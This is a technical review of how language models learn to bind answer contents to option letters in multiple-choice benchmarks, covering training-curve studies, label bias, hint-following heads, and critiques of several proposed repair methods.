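Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of the base Olmo 0724 7B model on their colour questions, with three worked examples. Accuracy was near chance after 80,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000. The last checkpoint comes from about step 652,000, so the change took about 3% of training.

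Missing knowledge can't explain the low early scores, because every question states the colour. Some of the change could come from the model learning to copy a word from the prompt, since only the finished models were tested on giving the colour in words. But copying is a basic skill that a model of this size probably learns well before step 80,000.

Some checkpoints that were almost perfect on colours still did poorly on harder datasets, so the jump doesn't show when the model could bind reliably on an exam.

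The gap between the letters' logits kept growing long after accuracy levelled off. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the right letter first, but only by a small margin. Much later in training, it gave that letter nearly all the probability. An early checkpoint can therefore match the final model's accuracy on colours but be much easier to shift to a wrong letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that such small margins may be why Li and Gao could reduce GPT-2's preference for "A" with a small edit to its weights.

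### Cloze and lettered scores during training

On exam questions, cloze scores usually start to rise well before lettered scores. Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU in both formats. Early in training, the cloze score was informative while the lettered score stayed at chance. The lettered score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off.

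The jump on the colour questions came at a similar point in the training of a closely related model. Olmo models of this size process about 4 million tokens per step, so steps 80,000 to 100,000 correspond to roughly 340 to 420 billion tokens. The match suggests that the late rise on MMLU came largely from the model learning to use the letters.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, checked whether a late start could be due to chance in one training run. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture that differed only in their random starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU with letters and 37.5% in the cloze format. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the lettered score implies that it knew about 1% of the answers, and the cloze score about 17%.

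They also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook its cloze score.

The lettered score doesn't always take off. Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Stable LM*, continued the training of Stable LM 2 1.6B, a small model from Stability AI, on mostly Arabic text. The table compares its training curve with the others:

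| Model | Test | Lettered score | Cloze score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-0424 | MMLU | Rises from about 400 billion tokens | Rises early, then levels off |
| Ten Llama-2-style 7B models | MMLU | At chance after 210 billion | 37.5% after 210 billion |
| Llama-2-style 13B model | MMLU | Jumps at about 800 billion | Higher until the jump |
| Arabic Stable LM 1.6B | ArabicMMLU | Doesn't take off in about 197 billion | Rises steadily to 41.1% |

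The Arabic result is odd because the original Stable LM 2 1.6B could answer lettered questions in English. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it scored higher with letters than in the cloze format on five of ten benchmarks. The skill may not have carried over to Arabic questions, or the model may have lost it during the extra training. Testing the Arabic model on lettered English questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

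The late start also matters to developers, who often compare two sets of training data by training a small model on each. If they score those models by letters too early, both will score at chance, even if one has learned more. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose during training, using a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint beat the one before. The ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 0.95 on MMLU in the cloze format and 0.09 with letters, and Madaan and colleagues recommend cloze scoring for such comparisons. Across 70 models, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92, so an early cloze score should still be some guide to later lettered scores.

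### How accuracy can turn gradual learning into a jump

A sudden rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice accuracy is calculated from a model's output in several steps. The evaluator takes the log-probability of each option, converts it to a probability, compares the options, and records only whether the most probable one is correct. Each step makes the score harder to predict from the model's size and training.

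The last step can create a jump by itself. Suppose a model has a fixed label bias that adds 1 logit to "A", and that training gradually adds logits to whichever letter is correct. With correct answers spread evenly over four letters, the results would be:

| Logits added to the right letter | Accuracy | Average probability of the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 43% |
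| 1.1 | 100% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 84% |

The model always answers "A" until the addition passes 1 logit, after which it is always right. Accuracy therefore jumps from 25% to 100%, even though the probability of the right letter rises smoothly throughout.

If a scoring threshold caused the jumps in accuracy, the probability of the right letter should rise well before accuracy does. Madaan and colleagues recorded both, and the probability didn't rise early. In their ten smaller models, the right letter's average probability after 210 billion tokens was 25.1%, almost exactly what guessing would give. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability jumped at the same time as accuracy, so a scoring threshold doesn't explain that jump.

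The same effect may explain part of Olmo's jump on the colour questions. Just after the jump, its margins are small, as in the fourth row of the table, where accuracy is already perfect but the model is far from certain. Judged by accuracy alone, the model seemed to have finished learning when it had barely passed the threshold for choosing the right letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the margins only on questions that the model answered correctly, so their results can't show whether the right letter was already gaining probability before step 80,000.

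A model could also make internal progress that doesn't change any letter's probability. In Chinchilla, a content gatherer has to find the right option before a correct-letter head can use that information to find its label. If one of these steps developed early, it would have little effect on the answer until the other worked too. Probing or patching checkpoints from before a jump would test this.

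### Small models that bind well

The main evidence that symbol binding depends on model size is that only the largest of three Chinchilla models could match a repeated word to its option letter. But the much smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B got every colour question right in Mueller and colleagues' tests.

Gu and colleagues' results show that on real benchmarks, too, larger models don't necessarily benefit more from lettered options. Stable LM 2 1.6B did better with letters than in the cloze format on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and a test of social reasoning. Five models with about 7 billion parameters, including Falcon-7B and the original OLMo-7B, didn't do better with letters on any of the ten benchmarks.

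Models of the same size can also differ. OLMo-7B's best MMLU score was 40.5%, in the cloze format, while OLMo-7B-0424, which has about as many parameters, scored 54.4% with letters. The 13-billion-parameter model needed about twice as many training tokens as OLMo-7B-0424 before its lettered score began to rise sharply. These comparisons show that neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens alone determines when a model learns binding. They don't show that larger models learn it more slowly, because the 13-billion-parameter model and OLMo-7B-0424 came from different developers and were trained on different data.

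Model size may still affect how reliably a model binds answers to letters on exam questions, since Li and colleagues found their 57-point swing between letters in a small recent model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Practice with lettered questions

Lieberum and colleagues attribute the Chinchilla result to the rarity of lettered questions in training data, which would account for most of the pattern above. A small model trained on many such questions could learn binding early, while a larger one trained on few could learn it late or not at all. If larger models can learn a rare format from fewer examples, size might also partly make up for limited exposure.

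*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), argues more broadly that training models on the same type of task as a benchmark makes them hard to compare. It treats this as legitimate, unlike training on the benchmark's actual questions, which is cheating. When the researchers gave models the same task-related training before testing them, abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly with scale did so less and less.

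*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites a finding that adding multiple-choice questions to a model's training significantly raised its MMLU accuracy but didn't improve its performance on tasks in other formats. If the questions had mainly taught the model new facts, its performance on those other tasks should have improved somewhat too. The paper also compared models' MMLU scores with how well the models compress ordinary text, which measures how well they predict it. The relationship was much weaker when models answered with letters than when they were scored in cloze format, as one would expect if some models had more practice with letters than others of similar general ability.

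But practice with lettered questions may teach a model one or more of several skills, such as binding letters to options, comparing options, recognizing that it should answer with a letter, or spotting an option that looks like a typical right answer. We can't tell from a higher MMLU score which of these it learned. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on data with the lettered questions removed, and give both the colour questions at regular intervals during training. None of these studies did this, so practice best fits the evidence but hasn't been established as the explanation.

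### Base and tuned versions of one model

Instruction tuning can improve binding in a model that does it badly. It almost eliminated Olmo-7B's errors on the two-option colour questions. But it isn't necessary, since the next release, Olmo v1.7 7B, did about as well without it. Llama2-7B's chat version was slightly worse than its base version.

A tuned model can also look better simply because the prompt suits it. Chat models read prompts in a chat format, which marks the turns of the user and the assistant, and a base model may never have seen those markers. Gupta and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 383 multiple-choice prompts in several formats. They compared it with Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version that the Allen Institute for AI had tuned on 939,000 examples of instructions and replies. These are the accuracies when the prompt contained no misleading hint:

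| Model and prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 48% |
| Base model, chat format | 3% |
| Base model, chat format after eight ordinary chat turns | 25% |
| Base model, chat format after the same text without turn markers | 14% |
| Tuned model, chat format | 56% |

In chat format, tuning seems to add 53 points. When each model gets a format that suits it, the difference is 8 points. The base model already had most of the ability needed to give the right letter, and its 3% score in chat format is so far below chance that the format must have been causing errors.

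Very little training fixed much of this. Gupta and colleagues tuned the base model on about 200 general assistant examples for 50 steps. They tested it before and after in chat format, on questions that another tuned Llama model had answered correctly. Its accuracy rose from about 3% to between 48% and 54%, compared with 73% for the fully tuned model. Two hundred examples on assorted topics are unlikely to have taught the model much science or built a new mechanism for binding.

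In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues located the change within the model by copying the first 12 of the tuned model's 32 layers into the base model. Accuracy in chat format rose from 3% to 72%, almost the same as the tuned model's 74%. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised it to 22%.

The attention heads they found to matter most for choosing the letter are in layers 15 to 20, outside the copied layers. One of these heads, head 24 in layer 17, is in the same position as the main decision head that Sun and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The base model's own late layers could evidently produce the right letter once the early layers handled the prompt properly. The early layers also process the labels, so tuning may have improved the information these heads use, but it didn't need to change the heads themselves.

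### A hinted letter and the heads that read it

Gupta and colleagues mainly study prompts that contain a wrong hint, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is incorrect. Models often give up a correct answer in favour of the hinted letter. In three of the five tuned models tested, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

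This dependence on a few heads doesn't seem to come from changes tuning made to the heads themselves. When Gupta and colleagues restored the base model's query and output weights in six of these heads in Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the model chose the hinted letter on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. Most of the base models also followed hints when given the questions as plain text.

Later training did change how strongly a hint affects the letter. Tulu 3 and OLMo-2 both finish training with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the hint raised the probability of the wrong letter more after this stage than before it. In one set of tests on the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the hint's effect grew by 7.5 percentage points. These comparisons used only questions that both versions got right without a hint, so a loss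 of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

A switch to a hinted letter isn't necessarily a binding failure, because the hint may change which option's content the model treats as correct. But the heads mattered much less when no letters were involved. When the prompt asked for an option's text and the hint gave the text of a wrong option, resetting the heads reversed only 15% of the switches in Llama and 20% in the small Gemma model. Some hinted errors may therefore come from how these heads handle letters, even if the model still treats the same content as correct.

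### GPT-3, Codex and InstructGPT

Robinson and colleagues suggested that training on code had improved Codex's binding. But InstructGPT improved nearly as much, or more, after a quite different kind of training. These are the accuracies with letters, in percent, on a test of story endings and on the reading questions in RACE-Middle:

| Model | Extra training | Story endings | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
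| GPT-3 | None | 70.8 | 50.2 |
| Codex | Code | 97.4 | 89.2 |
| InstructGPT | Instructions and human preferences | 97.6 | 89.6 |

Training on code and training on instructions may each improve binding, or the two models may have benefited from something they shared, such as extra lettered questions or simply more training. Robinson and colleagues couldn't vary the training to find out, because they could use all three models only through OpenAI's service. A fair test would have needed a fourth model, made by training GPT-3 for equally long on ordinary text.

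GPT-2 with extra code training and the smaller InstructGPT both had PPA scores close to the minimum, so neither kind of training was enough for these smaller models. Robinson and colleagues took this as a sign that size also matters, but Jurassic-1 Jumbo, the largest model in the comparison, did worse than GPT-3. A model may need both size and further training, but the study had only one or two models for each combination and no control over their data. Robinson and colleagues say they didn't explore what makes a model good at binding.

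In a small experiment that gives another reason for caution about code, Gupta and colleagues tuned the base Llama model on 200 chat-format examples about code instead of general ones. The model then gave the hinted letter on 81% to 91% of prompts in chat format, close to the 86% to 94% after general examples. For this behaviour, the subject of the examples mattered less than showing an assistant replying to a user. The result doesn't rule out that billions of tokens of code could strengthen binding in other ways.

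### Giving a letter and giving the right one

A model has to learn both that the prompt calls for a letter and which letter to give, and it can learn one without the other. The smaller Chinchillas had learned only the first, since they divided their probability evenly among the four letters even when the prompt contained the answer. The early versions of Mancelle-3B that answered in paragraphs had the opposite problem. According to *Steerable by Design*, they had already been instruction-tuned, so tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will answer with a letter.

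Worked examples in the prompt can make a model more likely to answer with a letter without much effect on whether it chooses the right one. With three examples, the finished Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied gave almost all its probability to the letter it chose. Without examples, that letter stood out much less from the rest of the vocabulary, but accuracy was similar. Scoring only the four letters would show little of this difference, though many of the model's replies might lack a letter if it wrote freely without examples.

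In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning and tracked both their accuracy and whether a program could extract an answer from their replies. The training questions covered science and had up to ten options, and the models were rewarded only for choosing the correct one. The options were shuffled on every pass through the data so the models couldn't earn rewards by memorizing letters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 88.9% of replies contained an extractable answer by the fifth training step. This rose to about 95% by step 20, but accuracy kept improving long after that.

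Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learned the format first and then became better at reasoning. The first part is convincing, but the later gains could also include better binding or better guessing among the options. Training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro from 31.5% to about 42%, while its score on maths problems without options rose only from 55.5% to 57.0%. Maths is a different subject, so this doesn't show that the science gains depended on the options, but the small maths gain is little evidence of a large general improvement in reasoning.

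Training the same model on maths problems alone had the reverse effect. Its maths score rose to 58.9%, but its MMLU-Pro score fell to 28.9%, and its score on GPQA-Aug, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 24.0% to 20.5%. Each GPQA-Aug question appears four times, with the correct answer once at each letter, so a model that always gave the same letter would score exactly 25%. A lower score suggests that some replies contained no usable letter. At least part of the drop may therefore have come from failing to give a letter, in which case the drop is a poor guide to how much science the model had forgotten.

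## Repairing the link between content and letter

If a change adds no knowledge to a model but raises its score on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, some of the model's earlier errors came from the format. Researchers have tried to raise these scores by training models differently, editing their internals, and changing the prompt or the scoring.

A higher score doesn't prove that the change repaired binding. The change may instead have weakened a label bias, made it clearer that the answer should be a letter, or let the model reason at greater length. The choice of questions can also produce a gain. If A is never correct on a four-option test, a model that always answers "A" scores 0%. Making it guess evenly among B, C and D would raise its score to about 33%, even if it didn't know any of the answers and couldn't match them to their letters.

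A convincing repair would leave the model's cloze score about the same and make it pick the right content under more orderings of the options. It should also work with labels and datasets not used in the repair.

### Training on letters and contents together

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B on about 100,000 MMLU training questions. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

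After training to output only the letter, the 7B model scored 54.6% on the MMLU test. Its accuracy rose to 65.7% when every correct answer was moved to A and fell to 45.6% when they were all moved to B. The 13B model had the opposite preference, scoring 54.8% with the answers at A and 64.6% with them at B. Bias is measured as the average size of these changes across the four letters. For the 7B model, this is (11.1 + 9.0 + 3.8 + 6.8) / 4, or 7.7 points.

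Xue and colleagues think this bias comes mainly from the fine-tuning data. The 7B model did best when the correct answer was A, even though A was the least common correct answer in the training questions (22.2%), so an uneven answer key doesn't explain the direction of its bias.

The first attempt at a repair was to train the models to write both the letter and the content, such as "C. yellow", with every token counting equally. This reduced the 7B model's bias but increased the 13B model's. The output order may be part of the problem. Because the letter comes first, the content tokens train the model to find the text for a given letter, but answering a question requires finding the letter for a given text.

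They then gave the letter extra weight in the training loss:

```
loss = loss on letter and content + 0.1 × (1 − p)² × (−ln p)
```

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. The extra term is about 0.0001 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.3, so it matters mostly on questions where p is low.

Their final method, point-wise intelligent feedback (PIF), adds one wrong answer to each training question. It pairs the content of a wrong option with a random letter and penalizes the model for finding that answer too probable:

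```
penalty = max(0, average ln P of the wrong answer's tokens − ln λ)
```

The threshold λ is between 0.0001 and 0.1. The published equations have sign and bracket errors, so this version follows the paper's description.

The table shows the results on MMLU, with PPA (consistency across option orders) in percent.

| Training | 7B bias | 7B PPA | 7B accuracy | 13B bias | 13B PPA | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
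| Letter only | 7.7 | 78.9 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 80.5 | 59.2 |
| Letter and content | 4.7 | 80.5 | 53.8 | 5.6 | 79.8 | 58.6 |
| Extra weight on letter | 3.0 | 79.8 | 54.4 | 3.1 | 80.9 | 58.7 |
| PIF | 2.7 | 80.8 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 | 60.0 |

PIF cut the 7B model's bias by about two-thirds, but PPA rose by only 1.9 points and accuracy by 0.4. If the training had repaired many binding failures, the model should have chosen the right content noticeably more often. The training seems mainly to have evened out accuracy across the letters.

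The wrong answers also don't target binding very precisely. For the corn question, PIF can make 12 wrong answers by combining three wrong colours with four letters. None of them is "A. yellow", the answer that would reveal a binding failure. Three of them ("A. grey", "B. blue" and "D. pink") pair a colour with its own letter, so they only teach the model that the colour is wrong. Xue and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain to showing the model wrong contents.

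Two control experiments weaken the case further. Adding a shuffled copy of each training question gave the 7B model the same bias as PIF, 2.7, with an accuracy of 54.3%. PIF also started from a model already trained with extra weight on the letter. Applying PIF directly to the original 7B model gave a bias of 7.9, a PPA of 73.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%, all worse than after training on letters alone.

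Xue and colleagues also argue that stronger binding reduces bias. They found that PPA and bias moved in opposite directions in 11 of 12 comparisons. But a preference for one letter itself lowers PPA, and their appendix derives an inverse relationship from the definitions of the two measures. The same pattern would therefore appear if training had changed only the bias.

On CommonsenseQA, where they trained the models separately, PIF raised the 13B model's accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered the 7B model's by 0.4. They didn't test whether training on one dataset helped on the other, or whether the gains held with labels other than letters.

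### Amplifying attention heads in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tried to repair Llama2-7B without any training. Their method, CEDE (causal effect driven debiasing), changes the outputs of the 32 attention heads that reacted most when the labels changed. They averaged each head's output over 1,000 questions with four sets of labels and treated this average as the head's bias. They then pushed its output on each question away from the average:

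```
new output = output + 20 × w × (output − average)
```

The weight w is larger for heads with larger effects and averages 1 over the 32 heads. For a head with a weight of 1, the difference from the average becomes 21 times as large. CEDE therefore doesn't remove the supposed bias. It amplifies whatever is specific to the current question, so that the average matters less. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

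| | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.59 | +10.34 | +0.52 | +0.47 |
| RACE-Middle | +2.10 | +13.24 | −1.25 | +0.31 |
| RACE-High | +1.16 | +5.36 | +2.99 | +1.52 |

Multiplying a head's output can't add knowledge about the questions, so the gains with Roman numerals are good evidence that the model's earlier scores understated what it could do. They are weaker evidence of a repaired link, because switching the same heads off had already raised accuracy with Roman numerals by about 7 points on average, compared with nearly 10 for CEDE. Both changes may have raised accuracy by disrupting a preference for one numeral.

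The small gains with ordinary letters fit somewhat better with the explanation that amplifying the attention heads strengthens the link between content and letter. Amplifying them raised accuracy on all three datasets, while switching them off lowered it on two.

CEDE also improved accuracy when the prompt contained a worked example, for instance from 27.6% to 35.7% on MMLU with Roman numerals as labels. But Yang and colleagues tested it only on Llama2-7B, with the same four sets of labels they had used to calculate the averages. They acknowledge that nobody could estimate an average for every possible set of labels.

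### An edit to GPT-2 that seems to contain the answer

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, report much larger gains from changing a single vector in GPT-2. An MLP block contains many fixed vectors and adds each one to the residual stream in an amount that depends on the input. In GPT-2 Small, Li and Gao found one in layer 9 that favours "A" and common words such as "The". They changed it like this:

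```
new vector = old vector − direction for "A" + 8 × direction for the correct letter
```

The direction for a letter is the vector that raises that letter's logit. After the edit, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on all five datasets, including ARC-Challenge, where Llama3-70B scored 93.7% in Gu and colleagues' tests. A 2019 model with 124 million parameters almost certainly hasn't learned all those answers.

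The formula probably explains this, because it seems to use the correct letter for each question, which would give the model the answer. An edit that always favoured the same letter could have produced only about a third of the correct answers on ARC-Challenge, because those answers were spread over B, C and D. Li and Gao's other repair, which swaps a head's attention to "A" with its attention to the correct label, also requires the answer key.

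The experiment also used only questions that GPT-2 had answered "A" when the correct answer was another letter, so its accuracy before the edit was guaranteed to be 0%. The results show that changing one vector can overcome GPT-2's preference for A, but they don't show that this preference had been overriding correct choices.

Li and Gao also gave GPT-2 Small a worked example without editing the model, and its accuracy averaged 46.7%. A was never correct in these datasets, which had two to five options, so a model that avoided A and guessed among the other letters would have averaged about 48%. The result is therefore weak evidence of a substantial repair.

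### Pruning weights and adding an option

Choi, Xu and Xue (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, propose one method that removes the parameters contributing to label bias and another that adds an extra answer option to the prompt. Adding an option also works on closed models, because it doesn't require access to the weights. They report higher accuracy and less bias for three models on several datasets.

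Their new bias metric measures how unevenly a model distributes its answers over the options. An even distribution is little evidence that the model binds content to letters correctly. If a model always picked the right content but gave the next option's letter, its letters could be perfectly balanced even though every answer was wrong.

The accuracy gains are more relevant, but removing a preference for one letter would raise accuracy even if binding stayed the same. Adding an option also changes the list the model compares, so any resulting gain could have a cause unrelated to letters.

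### Voting over option orders

Another approach is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and choose the content the model picks most often. This can recover the right answer from a model whose binding is unreliable. Suppose a model always settles on yellow but gives its letter only 40% of the time, and each of the other letters 20% of the time. Over the 24 orders of the corn question, it would pick yellow 9.6 times on average and each other colour 4.8 times. A vote would therefore usually choose yellow, even though any single answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

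The vote leaves the model just as unreliable when it is asked a question only once. It also doesn't help when the binding failure is consistent. If the model always gave the letter of the option after yellow, yellow would get no votes.

A successful vote also doesn't identify the original problem, because voting compensates for label bias and uncertainty between two contents as well as unreliable binding. The gain Khan and colleagues got from averaging over orders therefore doesn't show how often binding failed.

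The number of possible option orders grows quickly, from 24 with four options to 120 with five and more than 3.6 million with ten. *TINY* (Guda et al., 2025) reduces the computation needed for voting by storing the model's work on the question and context, which stay the same when the options are reordered. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) combines this with a LoRA fine-tuning method and a measure of bias that covers all orders and doesn't need the correct answers.

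Training could in principle give a model the benefit of voting while it answers only once. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try this in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, using a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for option order. A model can choose the same content in every order only if it links that content to the right letter each time, so training for consistency could strengthen binding. Showing that it did would require the trained model to choose the right content more often, including with unfamiliar labels.

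### Arguing for every option

*BiasPrompting*, the method in *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025), has the model argue for each option as if it were correct before answering. This is meant to make the model consider options it would otherwise ignore and recall facts that the list of options alone doesn't prompt.

This changes only the prompt, not the model's weights. But it can also help the model judge the content better, so a higher score alone isn't evidence of better binding. A fair comparison would score both the option texts and the letters after the same arguments. If only the letter score improved, the arguments probably helped the model match its answer to the right letter.

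### Choosing a format for each question

Lee and colleagues avoid the letters on questions where they expect the cloze format to work better. They first used grammatical rules to label each question with a format, such as cloze when an option completes a sentence. A classifier trained on these labels scored 17.0 points lower on OpenBookQA and 7.9 lower on MMLU than using whichever format was better for each benchmark.

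They then trained classifiers on the models' own results. They labeled a question with a format if the model answered correctly only in that format and also gave the correct option a higher probability there. If the model answered correctly in both formats, they chose the one where the correct option had a clearly larger lead over the second-best option. This raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.0 on WinoGrande, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU.

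If the correct answer's index leaked into the classifier's input, that would explain this pattern, because the index would help a classifier trained on the models' results but not one trained on grammar rules. For Llama-3.2-1B on HellaSwag, a perfect leak would give a score of about 72.1%, close to the reported 71.8%.

Lee and colleagues also tested the classifiers on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations that they had left out of training. The average gain was 0.07 points, so the method didn't carry over to a new dataset. Even a classifier without a leak would not repair binding, because it only decides when to avoid letters.

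### Worked examples and tuning on HellaSwag

Worked examples are the simplest repair, and Lee and colleagues' results show where they stop helping. This table gives the percent accuracy of four base models on HellaSwag. The last column is the cloze score with ten examples.

| Model | No example | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 36.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 79.8 |
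| Mistral-Small-24B-Base | 25.2 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 50.9 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 78.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25.3 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 43.8 | 43.4 | 80.0 |

With one or two examples, the top two models nearly matched or exceeded their cloze scores. The other two stopped improving after two examples and stayed at least 22 points below theirs. Those examples had already shown that the answer should be a letter, so a failure to recognize the format probably doesn't explain most of the remaining gap.

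Instruction tuning closed much of it. These are the HellaSwag scores of three base models and their tuned versions, each with one worked example:

| Model | Lettered, base | Lettered, tuned | Cloze, base | Cloze, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 43.1 | 77.1 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

Tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score with letters by 22.6 points but left its cloze score unchanged. If the model had learned that much about everyday situations, its cloze score should have risen too. This is stronger evidence of a problem with the lettered format than any of the purpose-built repairs provides, although Lee and colleagues weren't testing a repair.

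The problem also depends on the task. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could use letters on at least one continuation task, PIQA, which has two options per question. With two examples in the prompt, it scored 80.8% with letters and 81.1% in the cloze format.

Testing the base model in the hybrid format would indicate whether comparing four endings was its main difficulty on HellaSwag. Rotating the options would then help show whether tuning had improved binding or reduced a label bias.
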